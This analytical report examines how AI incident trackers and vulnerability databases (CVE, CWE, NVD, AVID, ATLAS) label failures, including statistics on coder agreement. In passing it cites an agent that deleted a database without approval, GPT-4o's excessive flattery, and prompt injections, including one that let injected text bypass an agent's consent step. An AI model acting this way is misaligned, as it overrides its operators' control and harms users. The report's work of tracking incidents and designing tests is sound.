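Harm is common in the third column and rare in the fourth at every level of autonomy. Fully autonomous systems look worse mainly because over half of their records describe attacks in the wild or safety failures, compared with 7 of 83 for assistants. When Kumar and colleagues reweighted all 487 records to give each level of autonomy the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42, 41, 34 and 45 per cent, in the order of the table. Some of the groups contain only one or two records, so this doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless. But an analyst without the disclosure field could not have noticed that disclosure routes were distorting the comparison.

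Some of the registry's fields contain little information. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't report how any safeguards performed, so evaluators can't use the registry to learn which ones work. The curator had to put 113 vectors under "other", and nobody could determine how much access the agent had to its tools in any record. One person made or settled the original labels. A second person checked all of them but could see the first person's choices, so we don't know whether two people working independently would label the records alike. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, a conflict of interest that could affect which cases they collected and how they coded them. They supply the quotations and merge decisions so that others can check their work.

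### How well harm predicts mechanism

A harm index would serve testers nearly as well as an index of mechanisms if each kind of harm had its own typical cause. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC by harm and failure mode. They found 41 harms, grouped into 12 categories, and 14 failure modes, which include human conduct as well as technical faults. Malicious use was the most common failure mode, with 198 incidents, followed by problems with collecting and processing data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80) and hallucination, or false output presented as fact (56).

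Some harms do tend to be associated with a particular mechanism. Malicious use was the most frequent failure mode for psychological harm, financial harm, political and economic harm, and harm to people's autonomy, a category that includes impersonation. Most of those cases involved deepfakes. All but one of the cases that combined hallucination with harm to human rights concerned AI-generated falsehoods in court.

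These patterns are less informative than they look. Malicious use was present in about 40 per cent of all incidents, so someone who always guessed it would be right fairly often without knowing the harm. Predicting the harm from malicious use is harder, because at least four categories of harm are common in those incidents. Even incidents that share both a harm and a failure mode can be dissimilar. For example, cultural harm from undisclosed or unwelcome use includes both students who cheat and publishers who replace human artists.

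The link also changes with the technology. Hallucination was a prevalent failure mode in systems that produce text, while malicious use was the most common one in systems that produce images, video or sound. Li and colleagues compare their results with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI. Harm to autonomy was the most common category in both sets, but most harms in the earlier set were not malicious. A tester who learned the usual cause of such harms from the older incidents would therefore prepare for the wrong problem in newer systems.

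Many incidents have no single mechanism. When a lawyer submitted a brief citing cases that a chatbot had invented, the coders recorded both hallucination and improper use, because the harm required both the false output and the lawyer's failure to check it. If a database allowed only one cause per incident, either the people who test models or the people who train lawyers would miss this case when searching by cause.

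Li and colleagues describe their analysis in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) as strictly correlative. Chart labels in the May 2025 version referred to failure modes that "precipitated" harms, but the published charts use "associated with". When the coders could not tell from a report whether harm had occurred, they assumed the worst case, as with a woman whom a chatbot had persuaded to have her dog put down. Some of the match between harms and mechanisms may therefore come from the coders' assumptions.

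### Finding what one looks for

The main objection to filing by mechanism is that the people who label incidents seldom know what caused them. Pittaras and McGregor concede this. Mandatory reporting would help, but Paeth and colleagues expect gaps even then, because logs may be incomplete or destroyed and customers may have altered the system. Saying that an AI caused a harm also implies a claim about what would have happened without it, which no log can record.

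Developers can also be unsure what caused a failure. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined badly. Anthropic, as described earlier, revised its explanation of its July security incidents after studying them for two months with full access to the transcripts.

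A deeper version of the objection is that investigators tend to find the causes they look for, which depend on their method. Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel made this argument in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), a study of eight accident investigation manuals. Each manual's assumptions about how accidents happen determined which factors an investigator would consider. People then fixed the causes that the investigation found. The study compared only the manuals and did not have investigators apply different ones to the same accident, so it supports the argument but does not measure the size of the effect.

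The AI taxonomies fit the pattern. Machine-learning engineers applied the Goals, Methods and Failures labels to look for technical causes, and found almost four per incident. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* includes organisations among its possible causes and attributes many incidents to poor organisational decisions and breaches of the law. The two groups studied different incidents, so their findings aren't strictly comparable. For the lawyer's invented citations, a coder confined to technical causes would look for a flaw in the model, while a coder using Hoffmann's scheme could also choose a failure of human oversight. A searcher would then find the case among chatbots' factual errors in both indexes, but among the cancelled visas and withheld painkillers only in the second.

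Defenders of mechanism labels reply that coders can mark their guesses as guesses, as Pittaras and McGregor propose, and can record more than one cause. Coders can also keep the supporting passages so that someone with a different theory can relabel the case. These measures make errors easier to find and correct, but coders will still omit any cause they didn't think of.

Judging from the registry, I think the most useful reply is to label what outsiders can observe. A news report may not explain why an agent deleted a database, but it may well establish that no attacker was involved and that the agent acted without approval. Those two facts were enough to expose the gap in InjecAgent. To repair the agent, an engineer would still need the logs that Ezell and colleagues want.

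### Categories that age

Mechanism categories can also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods from before the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its coders would now have to file most incidents under "other", where a searcher can't tell them apart. Adding categories solves that but makes records from different years hard to compare. If curators introduce a label for hidden instructions in 2024 and never revisit older records, that type of failure will seem to have begun in 2024.

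Pittaras and McGregor deal with ageing by leaving their list of labels open, so coders can add a cause when they first encounter it. Coders then need to check old records against each new label, and at three to five minutes per record, one pass through 750 incidents would take roughly 40 to 60 hours. Kumar and colleagues keep the original wording of each vector alongside its broad family. A later curator could use that wording to split up the 113 cases under "other" without returning to every source.

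Another solution is to describe what happened without mentioning the technology. Categories such as misuse and failed oversight will probably remain meaningful whatever replaces the transformer, but they are broad and group cases that need different tests. Krakovna's list suggests that a category can be both specific and durable. Specification gaming describes a particular relation between an objective and a system's behaviour, and it applies equally to creatures from a 1994 simulation and modern agents.

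## Vulnerability databases: filing by product and by weakness

Security researchers have their own index of mechanisms, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. It turned 20 in September 2026 and a month later listed 956 weaknesses, or kinds of mistake (MITRE, *News & Events*, 2026). Vulnerability databases put CWE labels on the same records as product names and severity scores, so a searcher can compare what each heading retrieves. MITRE has also published figures showing how much a class can shrink when only the categories change.

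### What each label retrieves

A flaw usually enters the public record when a CVE Numbering Authority gives it an identifier, such as CVE-2013-1913. Many of these authorities are the companies that make the affected products. Analysts at the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs, have traditionally then added three more labels, a step they call enrichment.

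| Label | What it records | What a search on it returns |
|---|---|---|
| CVE identifier | the name of one flaw | whatever people have published about that flaw |
| CPE (Common Platform Enumeration) | the affected product and versions | one product's flaws, whatever their nature |
| CWE | the type of mistake | different products with the same mistake |
| CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) | severity, from 0 to 10 | flaws of similar severity, whatever the product or cause |

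MITRE's *CVE → CWE Mapping "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* explains how to choose the weakness label. In its example, an imaginary product lets someone who has not logged in read sensitive data and run commands as an administrator by changing one parameter in a request. The weakness is an insecure direct object reference, meaning the software fetches whatever item the user names without checking whether that user may access it. The CWE label should not include the attacker's lack of a login, which is a precondition, or the exposed data, which is an impact.

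### Four levels of detail

MITRE arranges weaknesses in a tree with four levels. The higher levels leave out details such as the programming language or the resource involved, so they cover more flaws.

| Level | How specific it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | the most abstract | failing to make outside input safe (CWE-707) |
| Class | usually independent of any language or technology | letting outside input alter a command (CWE-77) |
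| Base | detailed enough to suggest how to detect and prevent it | letting it alter an operating-system command (CWE-78) |
| Variant | tied to a type of product, often a language or technology | letting it into a function that runs text as program code (CWE-95) |

A searcher who finds too few cases under a Base weakness can move up to its Class, much as Venn's enquirer drops one attribute at a time. MITRE asks people who label flaws to choose a specific weakness, either a Base or a Variant, wherever one fits. It marks vague weaknesses as "Discouraged" for labelling, and categories as "Prohibited" because they are only lists of related weaknesses.

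In October 2026 MITRE added a relationship called "Overlaps" for the uncommon case in which weaknesses partly overlap but neither is a type of the other. Curators can now also record the dimension on which two related weaknesses differ, such as the behaviour or the resource involved.

### How the 2025 Top 25 changed its classes

MITRE ranks the 25 most dangerous weaknesses by how common and how severe they are. For the 2025 list it used 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the formula. Let $n_X$ be the number of records with weakness $X$ and $c_X$ their average CVSS score. The subscripts min and max mark the lowest and highest values in the data:

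$$F_X = \frac{n_X - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}} \qquad S_X = \frac{c_X - c_{\min}}{c_{\max} - c_{\min}} \qquad \text{Score}_X = 100 \times F_X \times S_X$$

The labels' level of detail affects the score through $n_X$, though it is not a separate term in the formula. NVD analysts mostly choose from a simplified view of 130 weaknesses. In earlier years, before counting, MITRE replaced any label outside that view with its nearest ancestor in the view, and dropped labels that had no such ancestor. MITRE skipped this step for the 2025 list.

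CWE-269, improper privilege management, for example, has 219 records in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). The old method, which rolled all its children up into it, would have given it 633. That would have almost tripled its frequency score and, MITRE thinks, probably kept it on the list. Its disappearance is therefore poor evidence that programmers had become better at managing privileges.

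A tester who wants every record about privilege management, at any level, would find 219 of the 633 records by searching for the exact label CWE-269, a recall of 35 per cent. Searching the rolled-up class would return all 633, but only 88 of them are labelled CWE-250, a child of CWE-269 in which software runs with more privileges than it needs. A tester who wanted only those records would therefore have a precision of 14 per cent.

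The child category, CWE-250, matters for AI agents because MITRE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products* gives "Excessive Agency" as another name for it. If the database kept only the parent label, a developer looking for precedents for agents with too many permissions would have to pick them out from several hundred other privilege problems.

Splitting a class can change the ranking. In an invented example, the counts in the data run from 0 to 1,000 and the severities from 0 to 10. A weakness with 600 records and an average severity of 8 scores 48, while a second weakness with 300 records and an average of 7 scores 21. If labellers divide the 600 records equally among three narrower weaknesses, each still averaging 8, each of the three scores 16 and ranks below the second weakness, although the flaws are the same. Splitting can also alter the severity term, because a broad class averages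 mild flaws with serious ones. And if labellers merge the most common weakness with its children, $n_{\max}$ rises and every other weakness loses points.

The old method had kept four weaknesses on the 2025 list from being ranked before. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities* (2025) mentions buffer overflows and improper access control among the new entries. The new list was more detailed in some respects, with five Classes, down from nine, and three Variants, up from one, but it also included a Pillar, which the previous list had not.

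Several other things changed in the same year:

- Numbering authorities had supplied their own weakness label for 67 per cent of the records, up from 53 per cent.
- MITRE asked 281 authorities to review 9,468 records with vague or doubtful labels and, for the first time, gave them suggestions from a language model. It received answers on 2,459 records.
- One authority with 1,884 records under review had often listed both a precise weakness and its parent. MITRE deleted the parents, which lowered the counts of broad weaknesses.
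- There were more records overall. Cross-site scripting, in which attackers get their own code into a web page that others view, gained more than 3,000.

Comparing the 2024 and 2025 lists therefore cannot isolate the effect of granularity. Comparing 219 with 633 comes much closer, because both figures come from the same year's records. MITRE had not announced a 2026 list by 28 October 2026.

### Missing, vague and wrong labels

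These counts are only as good as the labels. Şimşek, Xia and colleagues, in *Fixing Invalid CVE-CWE Mappings in Threat Databases*, examined more than 280,000 NVD records as they stood in December 2024. They judged the weakness label invalid or missing in 55 per cent:

| State of the weakness label | Share of all records |
|---|---|
| Empty | 18.4% |
| "Other", for a weakness outside the simplified view | 10.8% |
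| "No info" | 10.0% |
| Prohibited or Discouraged | 16.2% |

Most of this is missing information rather than error. A record with a Discouraged label may still be on the right branch of the tree, so a searcher can find it by moving up a level. But someone searching by weakness cannot find the 39 per cent of records that have no label or only a placeholder. The simplified view creates some of these gaps, because analysts use "Other" when none of its 130 weaknesses fits.

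The NVD rarely improves old labels. In August 2021, 10,026 records had Prohibited labels, and by December 2024 the NVD had given valid labels to 502 of them (5 per cent). Between 2016 and 2024, about 4,000 updates removed information by changing the weakness label to "No info". But when analysts switched to another valid weakness, more than 90 per cent of the new labels were on the same branch as the old ones. A searcher who includes a weakness's parents and children should therefore recover many badly labelled records, though the search will also return more irrelevant ones.

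Şimşek and colleagues also built a program, FixV2W, to suggest corrections. It uses a knowledge graph, a network that links flaws to their weaknesses and to the products they affect. A model converts every item and every type of link into a list of numbers, so that adding a link's numbers to a flaw's numbers should give a result close to the numbers for the right weakness. For a record with a Prohibited category, FixV2W ranks the weaknesses in that category by how well they fit. For CVE-2013-1913, filed under "Numeric Errors", it ranked integer overflow first, which is the correction the NVD eventually made.

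The researchers trained the program on the 2021 data and tested it on the NVD's later corrections. For the 502 Prohibited labels, its first suggestion was right 52 per cent of the time, and one of its first ten was right 65 per cent of the time. It did much worse on Discouraged labels, finding the right weakness in 127 of 715 cases. Many of those labels had no children in the simplified view, so the program had no candidates to rank. The researchers tested only records that the NVD had chosen to correct, and they assumed the corrections were right.

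A specific but wrong label is harder to detect because the record looks complete. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) gives examples in which the software's fix contradicts the label. The NVD filed CVE-2026-28211 under injection into database queries, but the fix removed a function that ran text as Python code, and no query language was involved. The NVD labeled CVE-2024-25618 as missing authentication, but the software did authenticate users, and the mistake was in how it tied them to an identity.

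In all six of the paper's examples, the wrong label could have come from the record's description or from the flaw's impact. Descriptions often focus on what an attacker can achieve, so an analyst who reads only the description may file a consequence as a cause. Security analysts can often inspect the repaired code, yet they may still confuse harm with mechanism, as also happens in AI trackers. A tester searching for code injection would miss the Python flaw, and one searching for query injection would get an irrelevant case.

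### NIST stops enriching everything

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record (NIST, 2026). Submissions had grown by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 and were still rising by nearly a third a year in early 2026. NIST enriched almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year, but the backlog that began in early 2024 kept growing.

NIST still lists every CVE but now prioritizes three groups. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026), these are flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, flaws in software the US federal government uses, and flaws in software a 2021 executive order defines as critical. NIST moved its pre-March 2026 backlog into a "Not Scheduled" group. Users can ask for a particular record by email.

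The effect on a search depends on the label:

- **Product.** A record without a CPE name will not appear in a search by CPE, even if its description names the product. An empty result may mean that the product has no known flaws, or that nobody has labelled them.
- **Weakness.** The numbering authority may have supplied a CWE label, as it had for two-thirds of the records behind the 2025 Top 25. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also adds some. If nobody else does, the record drops out of the search.
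- **Severity.** NIST no longer routinely adds its own score when the authority has provided one. A search by score will increasingly compare ratings from many organisations, some of which are rating their own products.

NIST now mainly enriches records of federal, critical and already exploited software, so counts of weaknesses in those records no longer represent software flaws in general. A small AI tool popular with hobbyists could have many flaws and add nothing to the count. Trends are also unreliable, since a weakness may seem to decline after early 2024 only because fewer records have labels.

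At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants reported more duplicates and false positives as people used AI to look for flaws. Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat said that inconsistent product names and incomplete identifiers make it hard to tell which products contain a flawed component. Participants discussed one remedy, the package URL, which identifies a component by its source.

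The programme has also designed a trial for AI companies that want to become numbering authorities for the flaws their models find. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires these companies to check for duplicates, have a human validate each finding, supply a complete weakness label and link the product to a repository or download. If they comply, their records will arrive with weakness labels, and fewer records will depend on NIST.

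### Which AI flaws get a CVE

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that can be exploited, harming confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as a set of conditions that allows someone to violate a security policy. Numbering authorities may not assign or refuse an identifier solely because a product uses AI. But the definition covers only security problems, so an agent that deletes a database when no attacker is involved would often fall outside it.

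NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that models should almost never receive CVEs. NVIDIA compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. If the website passes an attacker's text straight into a query, the database works as designed and the website is at fault. Similarly, a model that responds to a hostile prompt is working normally, and the application should have controlled who could send the prompt or what happened to the answer. NVIDIA adds that most such attacks work on all models, so giving one model an identifier would not help anyone fix the problem. It makes a possible exception for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training, because users can replace that specific file.

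The programme's own AI Working Group takes a similar view. In October 2025 it presented a draft playbook to the CVE Board and emphasised that most problems arise in applications of models (CVE Board, 2025).

The argument is persuasive for patching, since the makers of an application can repair it and its users can install the update. It is weaker for test design, because if one model is unusually easy to manipulate, the resulting flaws will be spread across the products built on it, and a search by product will not reveal the common factor.

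Company policies leave out more failures. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules) and hallucinations from its CVE policy, and generally does not assign identifiers to flaws on its own servers. Leaving out server flaws matters little to administrators, who cannot patch those servers, but it matters a lot to testers who want to know how hosted assistants have failed. OpenAI's decision is not always final, because the programme's rules refer the decision to a higher body when an authority declines to assign an identifier to a publicly disclosed flaw.

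The CVE list contains few AI flaws. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. The agents marked 1.57 per cent, or roughly 2,000, as relevant to AI. Two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the software used to build and run AI. Only 0.52 per cent of the total, or fewer than 700, involved attacks on the AI itself. Anyone who treated the CVE list as a sample of AI failures would mostly study ordinary software bugs.

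### Prompt injection as a weakness

CWE's AI view, released in April 2026, contains 17 weaknesses. Thirteen occur in all kinds of software, such as missing authorisation. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists the other four:

- poor handling of inputs that someone has altered to fool a recognition system (CWE-1039)
- failure to check a generative model's output (CWE-1426)
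- prompt injection (CWE-1427)
- unsafe settings for generating output (CWE-1434)

According to Cisco, community members propose AI-related CWE entries, and the CWE AI Working Group discusses whether they are in scope before MITRE publishes them. An employee of the security firm Praetorian submitted CWE-1427 in June 2024, and MITRE published it that November.

MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing a user's input from the developer's instructions. It is a Base weakness under the command injection Class, so a search of that Class and its children will find it. But its official scope is narrower than the everyday meaning of "prompt injection". MITRE warns that a different label may be needed for jailbreaks and for indirect injection, where the hostile text arrives through a third party's material. EchoLeak,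 the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot described earlier, and the attacks in InjecAgent are all indirect injections. A tester looking for precedents for such attacks could therefore miss the most similar cases by searching only CWE-1427.

Flaws that involve several weaknesses cause a similar problem. One of MITRE's examples is a library that turns questions into database queries. An attacker could use prompt injection to make it run arbitrary Python code. A labeller could file the flaw under either prompt injection or code injection. MITRE's entry mentions both, but a record labelled only as code injection would be grouped with ordinary programming errors.

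GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability database, listed only 19 records with the label by August 2026. One concerned a tool in Amazon's Strands software for building agents, where injected text could bypass the step that asks for consent before the agent runs a command. With so few records, a single error matters. vuln.today's *CWE-1427* lists 17, and one of them, about 6 per cent of the class, describes an attacker who tricks an industrial control program into loading the wrong file, which has nothing to do with prompts. Someone probably meant CWE-427, which covers unsafe search paths, and typed an extra digit.

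MITRE acknowledges that people still struggle to separate attacks on AI from the weaknesses that allow them. "Prompt injection" describes what an attacker does, but a CWE label should name what the developer got wrong, and developers may disagree about that. If no present-day model reliably ignores hostile text, the avoidable mistake may have been giving the agent so much power, which would fall under CWE-250.

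### AVID and MITRE ATLAS

*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer collections designed for AI rather than adapted from a scheme for ordinary software. One of them, the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), classifies each problem by "effect" and by "lifecycle". The effect view has three domains (security, ethics and performance), and the lifecycle view has six stages of development, from understanding the business need to deployment.

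AVID can therefore hold problems that CVE would reject. One entry concerns a language model that rates the sentiment of sentences. "This film was filmed in", followed by a country's name, is neutral, but the model's rating depended on the country. AVID files this under ethics, as bias. It would not normally count as a vulnerability under the CVE rules, because it gives nobody access to anything.

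AVID's main limitation is its size. Krawczyk and colleagues found 40 vulnerabilities on its public site, all from 2022 and 2023, and ten reports, two of them from 2025. A searcher can learn from individual entries, but most combinations of domain and stage will contain too few entries for any estimate.

MITRE ATLAS lists attackers' tactics (what they are trying to achieve) and techniques (how they do it, such as poisoning a model's training data). It files attacks by technique no matter whose model was attacked, so it groups attacks that an index by product would separate. That suits a security team planning its defences, but a catalogue of attacks has no obvious place for failures without an attacker, such as the 92 in the Agent Incident Registry.

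### One flaw in many models

Whether a shared flaw gets one record or many depends, under the CVE rules, largely on how developers would repair it. Flaws that developers can fix independently should have separate identifiers. The rules then deal with several kinds of sharing:

| Situation | Identifiers |
|---|---|
| Several products contain the same vulnerable code | one |
| The products have the same flaw but don't share the code | one for each product |
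| Nobody is sure whether they share the code | one for each product |
| The products misuse another product's function, which they could have used securely | one for each product |
| There is no secure way to use that function | one |
| Nobody is sure whether a secure way exists | one for each product |
| An attacker evades a defence that is inherently imperfect | usually none |

Suppose twenty companies build assistants on the same language model, and all twenty assistants obey instructions hidden in web pages. If the companies could have used the model securely, for example by restricting what the assistants may do after reading a page, the rules call for twenty identifiers. If there is no secure way to let the model read untrusted text, the rules call for one. If an authority regards the attack as evading an inherently imperfect filter, it may assign none. Researchers have not settled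 which description is right. When it is unclear whether secure use is possible, the rules favour separate identifiers, so twenty is the most likely result once an authority accepts that the products are vulnerable.

The case of twenty different models is less clear. The sharing rule refers to code, but a model's behaviour comes mostly from its weights. Companies often adapt the same open model, so their versions may inherit the same fault. An authority would have to decide whether inherited weights count as shared code. On NVIDIA's view, the question would seldom arise because the models would not receive identifiers.

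AVID also lets curators attach several reports to one vulnerability. They could record a common fault once and add a report for each model that has it, so that a searcher could count either faults or affected models. AVID's public site has four times as many vulnerabilities as reports, so contributors have made little use of this option so far.

A count of CVEs is closer to the number of separate repairs than to the number of systems at risk. A flaw in a widely used library gets one record, however many products include the library, while the same mistake in twenty small plug-ins can produce twenty records. To find out how many systems a flaw affects, an analyst would need complete product labels, but since April 2026 NIST has been adding those mainly to its priority records.

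## Several labels on one record: coverage, agreement and gaps

A store can file the same record by model, by harm and by mechanism. The National Vulnerability Database puts product, weakness and severity labels on the same record, and an AI tracker can combine its own labels in the same way. In the twelve-record example, an analyst with all three labels could at least see that the three estimates differed. Real stores fall short of this because many labels are missing and people who label the same record often choose different labels.

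### Identifiers, facets and crosswalks

Librarians worked out how to give one record several labels long before AI. A printed book can stand in only one place, so a librarian with a single list of subjects has to decide whether a history of French medicine belongs under history, France or medicine. In 1933 the Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan published a scheme that described a book by separate aspects, such as its subject, place and period, which librarians now call facets. For an AI failure, the facets might be the model, the harm and the mechanism. A coder fills in each one separately, and a searcher can start from any of them.

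The AI Incident Database gives each incident a permanent number, so anyone can join the tables of labels that different organisations produce, even if they label the incident years apart. The database hosts the CSET, MIT, and Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomies side by side. Sidhu and colleagues explain that it does so on the assumption that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The contributing organisations, not the database's editors, are responsible for the taxonomies.

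The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for new taxonomies to have definitions clear enough to settle disputes, and neither too many categories nor too few. Each category needs a unique identifier, which would help prevent mix-ups like the one over which number MIT's fraud category has. Ideally, the categories also map to those of other major taxonomies. The policy favours contributors who will keep labelling new incidents.

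*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) takes the design further with the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which defines 56 general concepts and the relations between them. For example, an AI system has a purpose, a provider and people it affects, and a risk has a source, a consequence and an impact. A companion vocabulary, VAIR, adds 402 narrower terms, including 118 purposes and 44 sources of risk. Both have permanent web addresses, so the maintainers of two databases can show that they use a term in the same sense. Keeping the general concepts separate from the narrower terms also limits how much needs updating over time. The researchers revised their work through seven versions of the EU AI Act and found that the general concepts stayed largely intact while the narrower terms kept changing.

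They tried the scheme on two incidents from AIAAIC and one invented system. One incident concerns VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate whether someone will attack the same victim of gender violence again. Officers could raise the score but mostly trusted it despite warning signs, and some victims were at risk of going without protection. With separate labels, a searcher could find this case under policing, harm to health or over-reliance on software. If coders had labelled other trackers' cases the same way, a search for over-reliance would also find the case of the doctors who withheld painkillers because of a risk score. Three examples show that the terms can describe such cases, but not whether different coders would apply them the same way.

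Existing taxonomies need a crosswalk that translates the categories of one into those of another. This is easy if two categories differ only in name. But MIT's "malicious actors" and CSET's "financial loss" overlap without either containing the other, so no translation rule can pick out the malicious acts that cost someone money, and somebody has to go back to the records to find them. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* did something like this when it compared three sources of risks. It used a language model to assign each risk afresh to a Google DeepMind category, rather than converting MIT's labels into DeepMind's.

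### Filtering on a partly filled field

CSET labelled nearly 300 incidents in the AI Incident Database between June 2022 and June 2024, then stopped. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the hosted taxonomies covers the whole database. That is true of the human labels, but Mylius used a language model to label the full set of incidents in 2025, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative now has machine-made labels for 1,600 incidents.

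Suppose 160 of those 1,600 incidents involved financial loss, and CSET's 300 were a representative sample. Filtering on CSET's financial loss label would return about 30 incidents. All of them would be relevant, so precision would be perfect, and the user would see no sign that the other 130 were missing. Recall would be only about 19 per cent. When the labelled records are representative and the labels are correct, recall equals the share of records that have labels.

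CSET's labels are not representative over time because CSET stopped labelling a year before the Replit deletion of July 2025. A search by CSET's categories therefore cannot find that incident. Any apparent decline after 2024 would come from the missing labels, as with the NVD's unlabelled records.

Combining two partly filled fields makes the gap larger. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with Goals, Methods and Failures labels, out of more than 750. If the two teams had picked their incidents independently, about 54 would have both, or 7 per cent of the database. A search for financial losses caused by skewed training data would cover only those. (The actual overlap could be anything from zero to 188.)

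A tracker could print the number of unlabelled records next to the results. A tester who saw "30 found, 1,300 not labelled" would know to keep looking.

### More combinations than records

Even if every record were fully labeled, many combinations of labels would have no incidents. Ten harms, eight mechanisms and twenty models make 1,600 combinations, the same as the number of incidents in MIT's tracker. That is an average of one incident per combination, too few to estimate a frequency.

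Real incidents also cluster in some domains. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) uses an export of MIT's data with 1,498 incidents, of which 567 fall under malicious actors and only 24 under socioeconomic and environmental harms. Eight mechanisms and twenty models would divide each domain into 160 combinations. In the socioeconomic and environmental domain, at least 136 of these would be empty, however coders labelled the 24 incidents.

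Facets have an advantage over a tree of categories when a search finds too few cases, because the searcher can choose which label to drop. In a tree that divides incidents first by model and then by mechanism, moving up one level drops the mechanism, while facets let the searcher drop the model instead.

Mengesha and colleagues build this into their method for monitoring incidents. An analyst specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. A language model then sorts the incidents into full matches and partial matches, which fit only some of these four parts. If partial matches greatly outnumber full ones, the question may be too narrow, and the analyst can broaden it.

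### How often coders agree

Labels are useful for retrieval only if the searcher and the coder would apply them alike. Researchers usually measure this by having two people label the same records. The simple percentage of matching labels can mislead, because two people who guessed would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of records on which the coders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

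Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and decide whether an agent acted unprompted:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Coder A: no | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 incidents. By chance they would both say yes in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of cases and both say no in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 0.58, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.52.

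Suppose the store uses coder A's labels and a tester understands "unprompted" as coder B does. The tester finds 20 of the 30 incidents they would call relevant, a recall of two-thirds. If only 300 of the 1,600 records have labels, recall across all records falls to one-eighth.

The problem is worse for rare labels. If both coders apply a label to two incidents, each alone applies it to four more, and neither applies it to the remaining 90, they agree on 92 per cent of incidents. But kappa is only 0.29, and the tester finds two of the six relevant cases.

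*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,331 real AI incidents involving children, mostly from the OECD monitor, and compares two coders' labels on 150 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode. Researchers conventionally draw firm conclusions only above 0.80. The coders had most trouble telling improper use from malicious use, and breaches of social norms from breaches of rules.

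Part of the difficulty may come from allowing only one failure mode per incident. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. The researchers coded this as a reliability failure. They also noted that nobody had to confirm the alarm before the police responded, but did not count that as a failure mode. Someone searching for failures of human oversight would therefore miss the case.

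Coders can agree on every label even when the labels leave out relevant information. For *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), two people sorted 20 incidents into six classes and agreed on all of them. In two of the incidents, a model had invented legal advice or citations, so hallucination was the mechanism and legal liability was the consequence. The taxonomy had a class for each but allowed only one label per incident.

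*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) let coders add as many tags as they liked. When three of its authors tagged five security incidents, an average of 71 per cent of all the tags they used were shared.

Fewer categories and stricter rules improve agreement. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) gave engineers a rulebook with four root causes for failures of AI services. When 31 of the 156 incidents were relabelled as a check, kappa was 0.89. But a category as broad as "operational failures" is less useful for deciding what to test, so some of the gain in agreement comes from recording less detail.

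Aviation has faced the same problem for longer. The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) sorts the human causes of accidents, from a pilot's slip to poor management. *HFACS analysis of ROC air force aviation accidents* covers 523 accidents in the air force of the Republic of China (Taiwan) between 1978 and 2002. Agreement between coders, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.44 to 0.83 across the 18 categories, so a single overall figure would have hidden the weaker ones. In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* (2011), air traffic controllers and human factors specialists reached only low consensus, whereas *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016) found the system reliable.

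In *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, O'Connor, Walliser and Philips had 22 military officers classify one incident with the US Defense Department's version of the system. The officers' average kappa was 0.75, and they agreed strongly about which factors had *not* contributed. Similarly, most of the agreement on the rare label above came from the 90 incidents to which neither coder gave the label. But a searcher needs coders to agree on the factors that did contribute.

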